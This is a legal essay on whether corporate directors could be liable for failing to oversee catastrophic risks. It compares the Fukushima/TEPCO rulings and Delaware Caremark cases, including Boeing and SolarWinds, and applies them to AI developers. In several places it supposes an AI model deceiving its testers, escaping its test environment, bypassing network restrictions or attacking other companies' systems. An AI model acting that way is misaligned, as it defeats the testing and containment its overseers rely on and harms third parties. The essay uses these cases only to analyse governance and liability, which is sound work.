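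The Companies Act of 2005 turned the judgment into statute. Boards of large companies must decide on systems to ensure that the company operates legally and properly, and they cannot delegate the decision. The implementing regulations add rules for managing the risk of loss. *Developments in 2006* says, in a note on a food company's case, that the system must be in proportion to the scale and nature of the business. This standard is very close to the Italian test.

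In July 2009 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected a claim against a software company by an investor who had lost money when a fraud there came out. The investor argued that the company's president should have built better controls. A department head had told sales staff to forge orders with counterfeit seals. When the finance department and the auditors posted forms asking distributors to confirm what they owed, the sales staff persuaded the distributors to hand the envelopes over unopened and filled in the forms themselves. The Court held that the company had done enough to prevent the kinds of misconduct one would ordinarily expect, because it had separated sales from finance, had other staff check the orders and employed outside auditors. It also found no special circumstances, such as an earlier fraud of the same kind, that should have led the president to foresee this one.

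An AI developer could rely on this ruling if a model deceived its testers in an entirely new way, because that would resemble an ingenious fraud more than a routine one. But the exception for special circumstances could apply if the developer's own researchers had recorded similar behaviour in an earlier model, because the board would then struggle to call the deception unforeseeable.

The standard for adequate controls also changes as knowledge improves. Monolith Law Office describes a case about derivatives trading losses in which the court ordered the vice president who ran the trading to pay 6.7 billion yen but cleared the rest of management. The company had a risk-management system, and awareness of the risks of derivatives had developed rapidly only after the losses. By the same reasoning, safety controls that were acceptable at an AI developer in 2023 could be inadequate in 2026. The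 law firm Paul Hastings advises that directors have discretion over their controls but may have less depending on the interest at stake. It also advises them to treat government and industry guidelines as a basic standard. A court would probably give directors less discretion where a failure could kill people than where it could only distort the accounts.

### The warning at Fukushima

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off Japan's Pacific coast. Its seismologists concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a type that causes large tsunamis, could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. They put the chance within thirty years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular part of it. The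 Headquarters later rated its confidence in these conclusions as fairly low.

In 2008 engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary used the assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the ground around the reactor buildings was only 10 metres above sea level. Staff showed the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, in June. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method of estimating tsunami heights before the company committed to any construction. TEPCO had built no protection against a wave of that size when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) puts the resulting tsunami at up to 15 metres. The wave knocked out the plant's emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

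TEPCO's internal reporting did get the estimate to people who could act on it, so the dispute was more about their response than about a missing system. Hamabe argues in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the executives should have escaped liability if nobody had told them of the risk. Taken alone, that principle would reward directors for staying ignorant. The Daiwa duty largely removes that incentive, because directors who arrange not to hear about risks have failed to build the system they owe the company.

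### Two courts, opposite conclusions

The shareholders sued in 2012. Some belonged to a group that had been submitting anti-nuclear proposals at TEPCO's annual meetings since an accident at Fukushima in 1989. According to Taipei Times (2025), the shareholders argued that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster by steps such as placing an emergency power source on higher ground. The executives replied that the risks were unpredictable and the studies not credible. Japanese claimants usually find it very hard to obtain a company's internal documents, but Hamabe notes that the facts of this disaster had become widely known.

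The District Court accepted the government's assessment as scientifically credible. It held the executives to a heightened duty of care, beyond compliance with the law, because an accident could do so much damage. The judges did not object to Muto's request for further study, but they criticized the executives for leaving the plant unprotected while they waited for the answer. Workers could have made the important buildings and equipment rooms watertight in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022). Other utilities had already taken such steps at their plants, and TEPCO had done so in some parts of Fukushima Daiichi. The court cleared a fifth defendant, Akio Komori, because he had become a director only in 2010, too late to complete two years of work before the disaster.

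The High Court rejected the whole claim because it found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. The table compares its reasoning with the District Court's.

| Issue | Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Tokyo High Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the 2002 assessment | A credible scientific warning | One opinion among many, which the government's own disaster planners had not adopted |
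| Waiting for more study | Acceptable only with protective measures in the meantime | Understandable, because the data gave the executives no sense of urgency |
| Measures available | Watertight rooms, feasible in about two years | No duty to take measures against a tsunami they could not foresee |

In March 2025, three months before the High Court's judgment, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former vice president on criminal charges. It did not think the assessment would have made people recognise a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers that outcome a predictable application of Japan's existing law on criminal negligence. Hamabe stresses that a civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, so the acquittals did not settle the shareholders' case. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was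 pending in July 2025.

The High Court's view has some merit. A nuclear operator receives many alarming studies, and after a disaster the one that proved right looks far more authoritative than it did among the others. Directors also have some excuse for hesitating to act on an assessment that official planners have read and left out of their plans.

Even so, a director who doubts a warning must still decide what to do about it. A 6% chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima over thirty years is about 0.2% a year. If every such earthquake led to an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss would be about 27 billion yen a year. For a director who gave the assessment only a one in five chance of being right, the expected loss would still be more than 5 billion yen a year. That might not have justified a seawall, which TEPCO's staff thought would cost tens of billions of yen and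 take about four years to build. It would probably have justified watertight doors if they cost a small fraction of that. These figures use the eventual cost of the accident, which TEPCO did not know in 2008, and neither court made such a calculation. But the calculation supports the District Court's main point, that the evidence a board needs before acting should depend on how much the action costs.

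IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports a broader criticism from the shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai. He said that predicting earthquakes and tsunamis is still impossible, so under the High Court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety. His conclusion goes too far, because the High Court indicated that TEPCO's current directors might be liable if a similar accident happened again. But the court's approach does seem to allow a company one catastrophe of each kind before its directors must take the danger seriously, which is a poor rule for irreparable harms.

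### How the reasoning would apply to AI

Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk even more than seismologists disagreed about the Japan Trench. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, have dismissed such fears as far-fetched.

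TEPCO's executives could say that they had doubted a warning from outside the company. A chief executive who has publicly estimated the probability of an AI disaster cannot easily use that defence, and fellow directors would have to explain why they ignored the estimate. But a board cannot work out from an overall probability which model is dangerous or what to do about it. The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate was strong evidence because anyone could compare it with the height of the ground at the plant. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a result from its own tests, such as a finding that a particular model can guide a beginner through most of the steps needed to make a pathogen.

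Suppose the developer's scientists disagree about whether that result means anything outside the laboratory. Under the District Court's approach, the directors could ask for more research but would have to reduce the danger in the meantime. The High Court's approach would probably let them wait if official bodies had not accepted this kind of test as a reliable predictor and nothing suggested an attack was near. That would be very lenient in a field where official guidance often comes after the models it concerns.

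The District Court's approach works best when some interim measures are cheap. A developer could limit a worrying model to a few dozen staff, cut its access to outside networks, keep full records of what it does, or postpone its release for several weeks. A long halt to training would be more like shutting down the reactors, and a board could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before ordering one. Even a short delay can be expensive when competitors are releasing models, so directors would sometimes have a reasonable argument about cost. That argument would be weak if competitors already used the same measure, just as the watertight rooms at other plants weakened TEPCO's argument.

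Further study is also a less adequate response for an AI developer than it was for TEPCO. TEPCO's plant hardly changed in the more than two years between its internal estimate and the disaster. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years, so a study could easily finish after the company had withdrawn the model that prompted it.

### Where the comparison fails

Hamabe thinks the High Court excused TEPCO's executives partly because it treated the accident as a natural disaster. An AI developer, unlike a company hit by an earthquake, creates the hazard. It chooses how capable to make a model and can test the result, while no company can control or test a fault under the seabed. A court could therefore expect an AI board to know more about the danger its models pose than TEPCO's executives knew about the danger to their plant.

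A regulator's work could help either directors or the shareholders suing them. Japan's nuclear safety authorities licensed the plant and did not order TEPCO to protect it against a 15.7-metre wave, and the High Court gave weight to the caution of official bodies. AI developers cannot point to decades of official design standards that they have met, so their directors lack that defence. But shareholders also lack an official hazard assessment like the regional one that TEPCO's engineers used to calculate the height of a tsunami at the plant.

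Seismologists also had a record of large tsunamis on this coast, including one in the year 869 that left sand far inland. But in January 2024, in a separate case against the state summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024), the Tokyo High Court held that an earthquake on the scale of the one in 869 would not have made a tsunami above the level of the plant foreseeable. No AI system has caused mass death, so a claimant against an AI board would have to rely entirely on tests, smaller incidents and expert opinion, and would find it hard to persuade a judge who had considered the geological evidence insufficient.

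Causation is another obstacle to liability. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9, much larger than the one in the assessment, and Japanese courts have refused to hold the state liable because the accident might have happened even if the regulator had ordered countermeasures. *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the Osaka District Court did so again in September 2026. Similarly, a developer that had neglected tests for biological weapons might argue that those tests would not have prevented the cyberattack that occurred. This argument is weaker when the neglected precaution does not depend on predicting the exact accident. A seawall can fail if the wave is higher than expected or comes from another direction, but watertight rooms protect equipment from many kinds of flood. For an AI developer, strict limits on who can use a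 dangerous model, or a reliable way to shut it down, could provide similarly broad protection.

The shareholders also had an advantage that would often be missing in an AI case. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accidents without proof of fault and without limit, so the harm to people who lived near Fukushima became an enormous loss to TEPCO, which its shareholders could ask the directors to repay. Victims of an AI disaster would usually have to prove negligence or a defective product before the developer owed them anything, so the company's loss could be far smaller than the harm.

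Shareholders of another Japanese utility, Hokuriku Electric, went to court before any accident to try to prevent the restart of the company's two reactors at Shika. They relied on Japan's Companies Act, which lets shareholders ask a court to stop directors from breaching their duties when irreparable harm to the company is likely. They argued that an accident was too likely and the necessary safety work too expensive. The court dismissed the claim, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

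## What must be proved under Delaware's duty of oversight?

The Tokyo courts disagreed about what careful executives should have done with a tsunami warning. A Delaware court would ask the narrower question of whether the directors knew they were failing to do their job. A shareholder can prove this by showing that the directors never tried to set up a system for reporting a serious risk to the board, or that they had one and consciously ignored the reports. Showing that the directors were careless or that the system worked badly is not enough. Judges have let more of these claims proceed since 2019, but most still end in dismissal or settlement, so the law consists largely of rulings on what a shareholder must allege.

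### The reporting system in Caremark

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), an opinion by William Allen, then the chancellor, or chief judge, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company-law disputes without a jury. Caremark supplied infusion and growth-hormone therapy and had about 7,000 employees in ninety branches. Federal law barred health companies from paying for referrals of patients whose care the government funded, and Caremark had consultancy and research contracts with doctors who prescribed its products. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a hormone and had done almost none of the consulting in his contract. In August 1994, a day after the first indictment, shareholders began suing the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Caremark later pleaded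 guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

Allen only had to decide whether to approve a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised a compliance committee and some tighter procedures. He approved it because he thought the claims were "extremely weak". Caremark already had an internal audit plan, an ethics committee, written rules against paying for referrals and a hotline for reporting violations. Its outside auditors had found no material weakness in its controls, and its lawyers had advised that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. The best-known statement of the duty therefore comes from a case in which the directors had very probably fulfilled it and neither side was still arguing that they had breached it.

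In explaining why the claims were weak, Allen distinguished between losses that follow from a board's decision and those that follow from "unconsidered inaction". The business judgment rule covers the board's decisions, but employees whom the directors never meet make most of a large company's choices, and some of those choices can ruin it. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read this to mean only that such directors may assume their employees are honest. Directors must still try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they have concluded is adequate to give management and the board timely information about legal compliance and business performance.

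"Adequate" means something different in Delaware than in Italy or Germany. The Munich court in the Siemens case decided for itself whether the compliance system was good enough. Allen left the level of detail to the board's business judgment and asked only whether the directors had honestly concluded that the system was adequate. He thought that "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" could establish a lack of good faith, such as when a board made no attempt to have a reporting system. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, but thought this difficulty probably benefits shareholders, because capable people would refuse to join boards if they could lose their savings over something an employee did in a distant branch.

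### Why bad faith became the test

Allen described the duty as part of the duty of care, and at one point referred to directors who "should have known" about violations, which is the language of negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the matter ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions to the authorities, and shareholders sued fifteen present and former directors. Holland, writing for the whole court, upheld the dismissal and adopted the Caremark standard. AmSouth's board had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports from it.

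Under *Stone*, a plaintiff can establish liability in two ways. In a missing-system claim, the plaintiff must show that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In an ignored-warning claim, the plaintiff must show that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so didn't learn of problems that needed their attention. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations. The court treated this knowing failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting in good faith for the company.

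Moving the duty of oversight from care to loyalty changed which claims for damages can succeed. Since 1986, Delaware has allowed a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have such a clause. Caremark had one, and its directors planned to rely on it if the settlement failed. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. If oversight had remained part of the duty of care, these clauses would have defeated almost every claim for damages before a judge looked at what the board had done. They do not block a claim for breach of loyalty, but the plaintiff has to prove a guilty state of mind.

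That standard is harder to prove than gross negligence, which in Delaware company law already means something close to recklessness. Suppose the directors of an AI developer spend ten minutes a year on catastrophic risk and do not understand the slides they are shown. They may well be grossly negligent, but they are not acting in bad faith if they sincerely believe that ten minutes is all the job requires. *Where is the Care in Caremark?* (Kershaw, 2025) describes company law as balancing the power it gives to experts against control over them, with no fixed point at which the balance is right. On oversight, Delaware places a great deal of trust in directors and gives courts very little control over them.

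Oddly, the test also leaves a director who understands the danger more exposed to liability than one who does not. A former machine-learning researcher on the board would find it harder to say that the absence of any containment reports had seemed normal. But a plaintiff would need evidence that the director knew they were neglecting their duty, not only that they knew the technology was dangerous.

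### Blue Bell's missing system

For two decades, few oversight claims survived a motion to dismiss. Shapira (2025) writes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that until recently there was surprisingly little company law on who is accountable for compliance failures. This changed in June 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream manufacturers in the United States, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015, and three people who ate its products died. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept a private investment that diluted the existing shareholders. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*, management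 received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and none of them appeared in the minutes of that year's board meetings.

Jack Marchand, a shareholder, had obtained those minutes before he sued. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Board Oversight* (2019) lists the gaps in the board's arrangements that persuaded the justices. In substance, the complaint alleged that:

- no board committee dealt with food safety;
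- no rule or routine required management to tell the board about food-safety practices, risks or test reports;
- the board had no schedule, quarterly or otherwise, for considering the main food-safety risks;
- management passed on some favourable information but held back reports that gave a much worse picture;
- the minutes contained no sign of regular discussion of the subject.

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had sanitation manuals, outside laboratories tested its products, federal and state inspectors visited its plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Court of Chancery accepted this defense and dismissed the claim because it thought Marchand was complaining that the company's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. The Supreme Court disagreed. In a passage that The Texas Lawbook quotes, Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that obeying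 the food regulations proved at most that managers were meeting routine legal requirements "in a nominal way". Compliance did not suggest that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) reports the court's bottom-line requirement that the board must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try".

This part of the ruling matters most for AI developers. A developer can employ many safety researchers, publish a detailed safety framework and pay outside experts to test its models, and its board can still be in the same position as Blue Bell's if nothing requires the results to reach the directors. Like Blue Bell's sanitation manuals, the framework would be good evidence of what management did but very little evidence that the board was monitoring safety.

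The case may apply less readily to companies with many products. Blue Bell made only one, and the court stressed that the board had no controls to ensure that it was safe to eat. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) raises the possibility that fewer risks will count as mission-critical at companies with a wider range of products. Anthropic earns its money from AI models, so it resembles Blue Bell. Alphabet and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, and their directors could argue that model safety is one important subject among many. That argument is weak for dangers large enough to threaten the whole group, such as a catastrophe.

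The 2019 decision also decided only that Marchand's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. The trial opened in February 2026. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). This testimony could hurt the outside directors' defense, because it suggests how much they might have learned from a proper reporting system. It could also help them, because it suggests that a senior manager was determined to keep bad news from spreading.

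Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the Blue Bell trial as the first Caremark trial to finish. A trial of Meta's directors over the company's handling of user data began in July 2025, but the parties settled for $190 million. The Blue Bell case was still awaiting judgment at the start of April 2026. Bloomberg Law thought a decision for Blue Bell's directors "highly probable", although their testimony about how risks were reported to them had evidently surprised the court.

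### Clovis and McDonald's

Four months after *Marchand*, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that the directors of Clovis Oncology had ignored warnings. Clovis had no drug on the market and depended on one experimental treatment for lung cancer. The rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count a patient's response only after a second scan had confirmed it. The shareholders alleged that the directors did nothing after receiving reports showing that managers were counting unconfirmed responses. The case is a useful precedent for AI because a frontier developer's most dangerous work may also come before release. *Clovis* suggests that the duty applies at that stage if the company is already bound by rules about how it must conduct the work.

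In January 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company under the board. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources over widespread sexual harassment. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* explains that officers must report red flags up the chain of responsibility, particularly those in their own area and possibly very serious ones elsewhere. The plaintiff must still show bad faith. The court later dismissed the claim against McDonald's directors, who had tried to deal with the problem once they knew of it.

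At an AI developer, this could make the head of security liable to the company for knowingly withholding a report that a model had escaped its test environment, even if the directors were blameless because they never heard of it. It also gives people in such jobs a personal reason to send written warnings upwards, which makes it harder for the directors to claim ignorance.

### Boeing before and after its reforms

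Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's board for bad-faith oversight. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The complaint succeeded on both grounds in *Stone* because the directors had also treated the first crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation rather than a warning about the aircraft.

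The parties settled two months later. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a commentary on the litigation, places the settlement among the largest ever reached in a derivative suit. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board and a safety organisation that reported to this committee and to the chief engineer. It also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

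On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet above Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Factory workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place so they could open it and repair some rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Three public pension funds sued 25 directors and officers. Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, returned to the lower court to hear the case and dismissed it on 13 August 2026. Her opinion, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), described a board very different from the one in the earlier case.

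| | Suit over the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Suit over the 2024 door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports to directors | Occasional, and mainly about production and other business matters | Routine reports on incidents, defects, suppliers, training, tools, record-keeping and retaliation against staff |
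| Result | Claim proceeded, then settled | Claim dismissed |

The pension funds tried to turn the new reporting against the directors. Their complaint contained 95 pages of board and committee reports about manufacturing problems, nearly all of which they called red flags. Zurn thought this would convert good practice into evidence of disloyalty, and she agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She rejected the alleged warnings for four reasons:

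- Many of them, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, concerned business risk and did not point to a breach of law.
- Some had not reached the directors in a form that told them what was wrong.
- Others concerned problems that management was already working on.
- Several had no connection with the door plug, including loose debris left in aircraft and pressure on safety inspectors.

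Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarizes the test in three parts. A red flag must clearly indicate illegality or coming harm to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and the red flag must be closely related to the harm that follows.

Zurn's reasoning is very generous to boards when management is already working on a problem. Boeing's employees sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as complete when it had not been done correctly. In 2023, directors received a report that the rate of such violations had been steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem that management was addressing in stages. The Munich court, which faulted Siemens' board for not checking whether its measures worked, might well have asked Boeing's directors why they had accepted two years without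 progress.

Zurn's treatment of missing records is harder to defend. The workers who removed the bolts did not record it and closed the plug without a quality inspection, so the failure to keep removal records was very close to the cause of the accident. Reports in 2022 and 2023 had disclosed that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. According to a later plea agreement, numerous FAA actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's policy on removals. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, and Zurn would not infer it. A careful director who heard about formal action by the regulator would have asked what it concerned. Under a bad-faith test, however, failing to ask is at most careless unless the director was deliberately avoiding the answer, so a vague report can protect a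 board better than a precise one.

The pension funds also argued that the directors had approved production targets the factories could not meet safely. The funds relied on the *Massey* litigation, in which shareholders alleged that the mining company had deliberately broken safety law to save money. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing, which had postponed its targets by months when quality problems or regulators required it. An AI board accused of rushing a model to release could use the same defence if it had ever delayed a launch for safety reasons.

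A structure that exists and that the directors pay attention to will almost always satisfy the duty, even when it fails. Zurn wrote that "Delaware law does not hold corporate fiduciaries liable merely because a general risk materialized." There is a good argument for this rule. If detailed reports could later serve as proof of bad faith, directors would ask for fewer of them and know less about the risks they are supposed to oversee. But the duty does much more to make a company create a safety committee than to make that committee effective. The first Boeing suit obtained a structure that might not have existed otherwise, and the second showed how little a shareholder can do about its performance.

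Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed the law. Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as narrowing directors' and officers' potential liability. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), who represented Boeing and the defendants, present it in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* as confirming existing limits. The authorities Zurn cites mostly support the second view, but she applied them to a company whose failures had already killed hundreds of people, and later boards will cite the case for that reason. Oversight claims can still survive a motion to dismiss. One against a drug maker did so in September 2025 (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026), and another, about sexual misconduct,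 did so in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup*, 2026).

### What a complaint against an AI developer's board would need

A plaintiff's main task is to survive a motion to dismiss, because companies then tend to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that a case over opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million after the court refused to dismiss it.

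Suppose a model escapes a Delaware developer's test environment and damages other companies' systems, and the developer pays heavy fines and compensation. To recover that money from the directors, a shareholder would need specific facts on each of the points below, mostly from the company's own records. The facts would have to implicate enough directors that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue.

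1. **The risk was central to the company.** This is easy to allege against a company that does little except train and sell models. The complaint should also identify a binding law that the company broke or was about to break, because courts leave purely commercial risks to the board.

2. **The board had no system for this risk, or it ignored a warning.** For a missing-system claim, the shareholder would copy the list from *Marchand*: no committee responsible for containment, no schedule for discussing it, no rule requiring test results to go to the directors, and nothing in the minutes. Company B in the earlier example, where nobody tested the model and researchers could not reach the board, fits this description well. OpenAI does not, since it has a safety committee that can stop a release. Against a board like OpenAI's, a shareholder would almost certainly have to prove an ignored warning.

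3. **If the claim rests on a warning, the directors received it and could tell what it meant.** A memo to the board saying that this model had twice bypassed its network restrictions, and that the same restrictions were still in place, would probably be clear enough. A quarterly chart that rated "containment" as an amber risk would not. A warning that stopped with the head of safety might support a claim against that officer, but it would not help against the directors unless the board had no reporting system at all.

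4. **The directors made no honest attempt to respond.** After *Boeing*, this may be the hardest point in an ignored-warning claim. If management had told the board about new access controls and extra staff training, the claim would probably fail even if neither had worked. The shareholder would need to show that the directors dropped the subject, or that they knew the plan existed only on paper.

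5. **The directors knew they were failing in their duty.** Direct proof is rare, so a court usually infers this from how complete the failure was. Good evidence would be an email in which a director opposed creating a safety committee because its minutes might be used in court, or a record showing that the board had cancelled its safety briefings after lawyers advised that it needed them.

6. **The failure was connected to the harm.** Warnings that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not support a claim about a model that escaped and attacked computers. A missing-system claim depends less on a matching warning, because the complaint is that no warning of any kind could reach the board. But the system that the board lacked still has to be one that would have covered the risk that materialised.

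7. **The company lost money as a result.** Fines, compensation and lost customers all count. The shareholder would also have to address whether a functioning system would have prevented the loss, though Allen noted in *Caremark* that it might be for the directors to prove that it would not have. A developer could argue that its model escaped through a flaw that no test then in use would have found. That defence would be stronger for a board that had asked for tests than for one that had never asked whether there were any.

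## Does Delaware's duty cover dangers that no law regulates?

It may, but no Delaware court has held directors liable on that basis. Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss have usually involved a company that broke the law. An AI developer could cause a disaster without breaking any statute, because legislators have written few rules about which abilities a model may have. Its directors would call the danger a business risk, and Delaware judges leave business risks almost entirely to boards. Shareholders would reply that a danger to human life should be treated like food safety and airworthiness, whether or not a legislature has acted.

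### Legal risk and business risk

Directors may not have their company break the law, even for profit, because Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business. Suppose a mining company could save $100 million by ignoring a ventilation rule and expected to pay $10 million in fines. A director who knowingly approved the plan would be disloyal to the company, even if the company came out $90 million ahead.

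The shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, accused its directors of something similar after an explosion killed 29 people at its Upper Big Branch mine in 2010. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative*, Strine described managers who were convinced they knew better than the safety authorities and treated regulators as adversaries with the board's knowledge. The shareholders had asked him to stop the sale of Massey to a competitor, partly because of the potential value of their claims against the directors. He let the sale go ahead, but found that they had probably stated a valid oversight claim, according to Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). No court ruled on the directors' liability. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017) reports that the Court of Chancery eventually dismissed the derivative claims because the shareholders had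 lost the right to pursue them when the sale closed.

A statute makes a judge's task easier in such a case. The legislature has already weighed the benefits of the activity against its dangers, whereas without a statute the judge would have to decide how much danger was too much. The statute also sets out what the company must do, which helps to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting it.

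### Citigroup's mortgage losses

By late 2007 Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. It had packaged such loans into securities and promised some buyers that it would take the securities back at their original value. In January 2008 it announced a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the risk.

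Chandler (2009) dismissed the shareholders' oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders admitted that Citigroup had a system for monitoring risk, including a board committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The red flags they cited were mostly public news, such as a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the bankruptcy of another lender and cuts in credit ratings. These showed that the mortgage market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was doing anything wrong.

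Chandler also objected more broadly that judges cannot reliably tell a bad decision from bad luck. If twenty banks each take a sensible risk with a 5% chance of failure, about one will fail, and a court will probably see only that one. Banks also earn their returns by taking risks. In a footnote, Chandler asked why, if directors had to pay for failing to predict the crash, they should not also have to pay for failing to profit from it. He wrote that "even catastrophic losses" were not evidence of misconduct.

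He did accept that a shareholder might win a claim about business risk "under some set of facts". Gentile and Christensen (2009), whose law firm had represented Citigroup and its directors, concluded that a duty to oversee business risk might survive in theory but would be extremely hard to enforce.

The Citigroup decision is a strong precedent in favor of an AI board that knew about a danger and accepted it. It helps less if the board had no means of learning about the danger, because Citigroup's directors had a committee to oversee risk and the shareholders were really complaining about the bank's investments.

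### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, exposing as many as 18,000 customers. After the company disclosed the attack in December 2020, its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

The board oversaw cybersecurity poorly. In the 26 months between the company's share offering and the attack, the full board never discussed the subject. One committee heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned to revisit the subject in January 2020, but never did. For at least two years, the company used the password "solarwinds123" in a way that could have let intruders in. An outsider reported this to the technical staff, but the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone told the directors.

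Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the case, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). He agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for companies that provide online services, but gave several reasons why the claim failed:

- SolarWinds had not broken any law. The federal securities regulator's guidance concerned what companies should tell investors about cyber risk, and the stock exchange's guide was not binding.
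- Two genuine committees were responsible for the subject. Their failure to report to the full board was "far from ideal", but it suggested carelessness more than bad faith.
- The directors had received no warning that called for action. Glasscock regarded the 2019 briefing as an example of oversight, and thought that ignoring general warnings to the industry was bad practice but not bad faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court (2023) affirmed the decision for the reasons Glasscock had given.

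Glasscock also interpreted *Marchand*, the ice cream case, narrowly. In his view, the lack of a system for a particular risk does not itself prove bad faith. Shareholders must show that the directors' bad faith caused the lack, and he thought this distinction mattered even more where no law applied. An AI developer's shareholders might therefore show that its board lacked all the same committees and reports as the board in *Marchand* and still lose.

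Glasscock also doubted whether a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to anything the board had done. In an earlier case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, the judge had called the company "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". This objection would affect some AI harms more than others. It would apply directly if a foreign government stole a model, because the developer would be a victim much as SolarWinds was. If a customer used the model to make a pathogen, the customer would commit the crime, but the developer would have supplied the tool. If the model escaped from its test environment without help, the objection would not apply because there would be no outside criminal, and the case would look more like one about contaminated ice cream.

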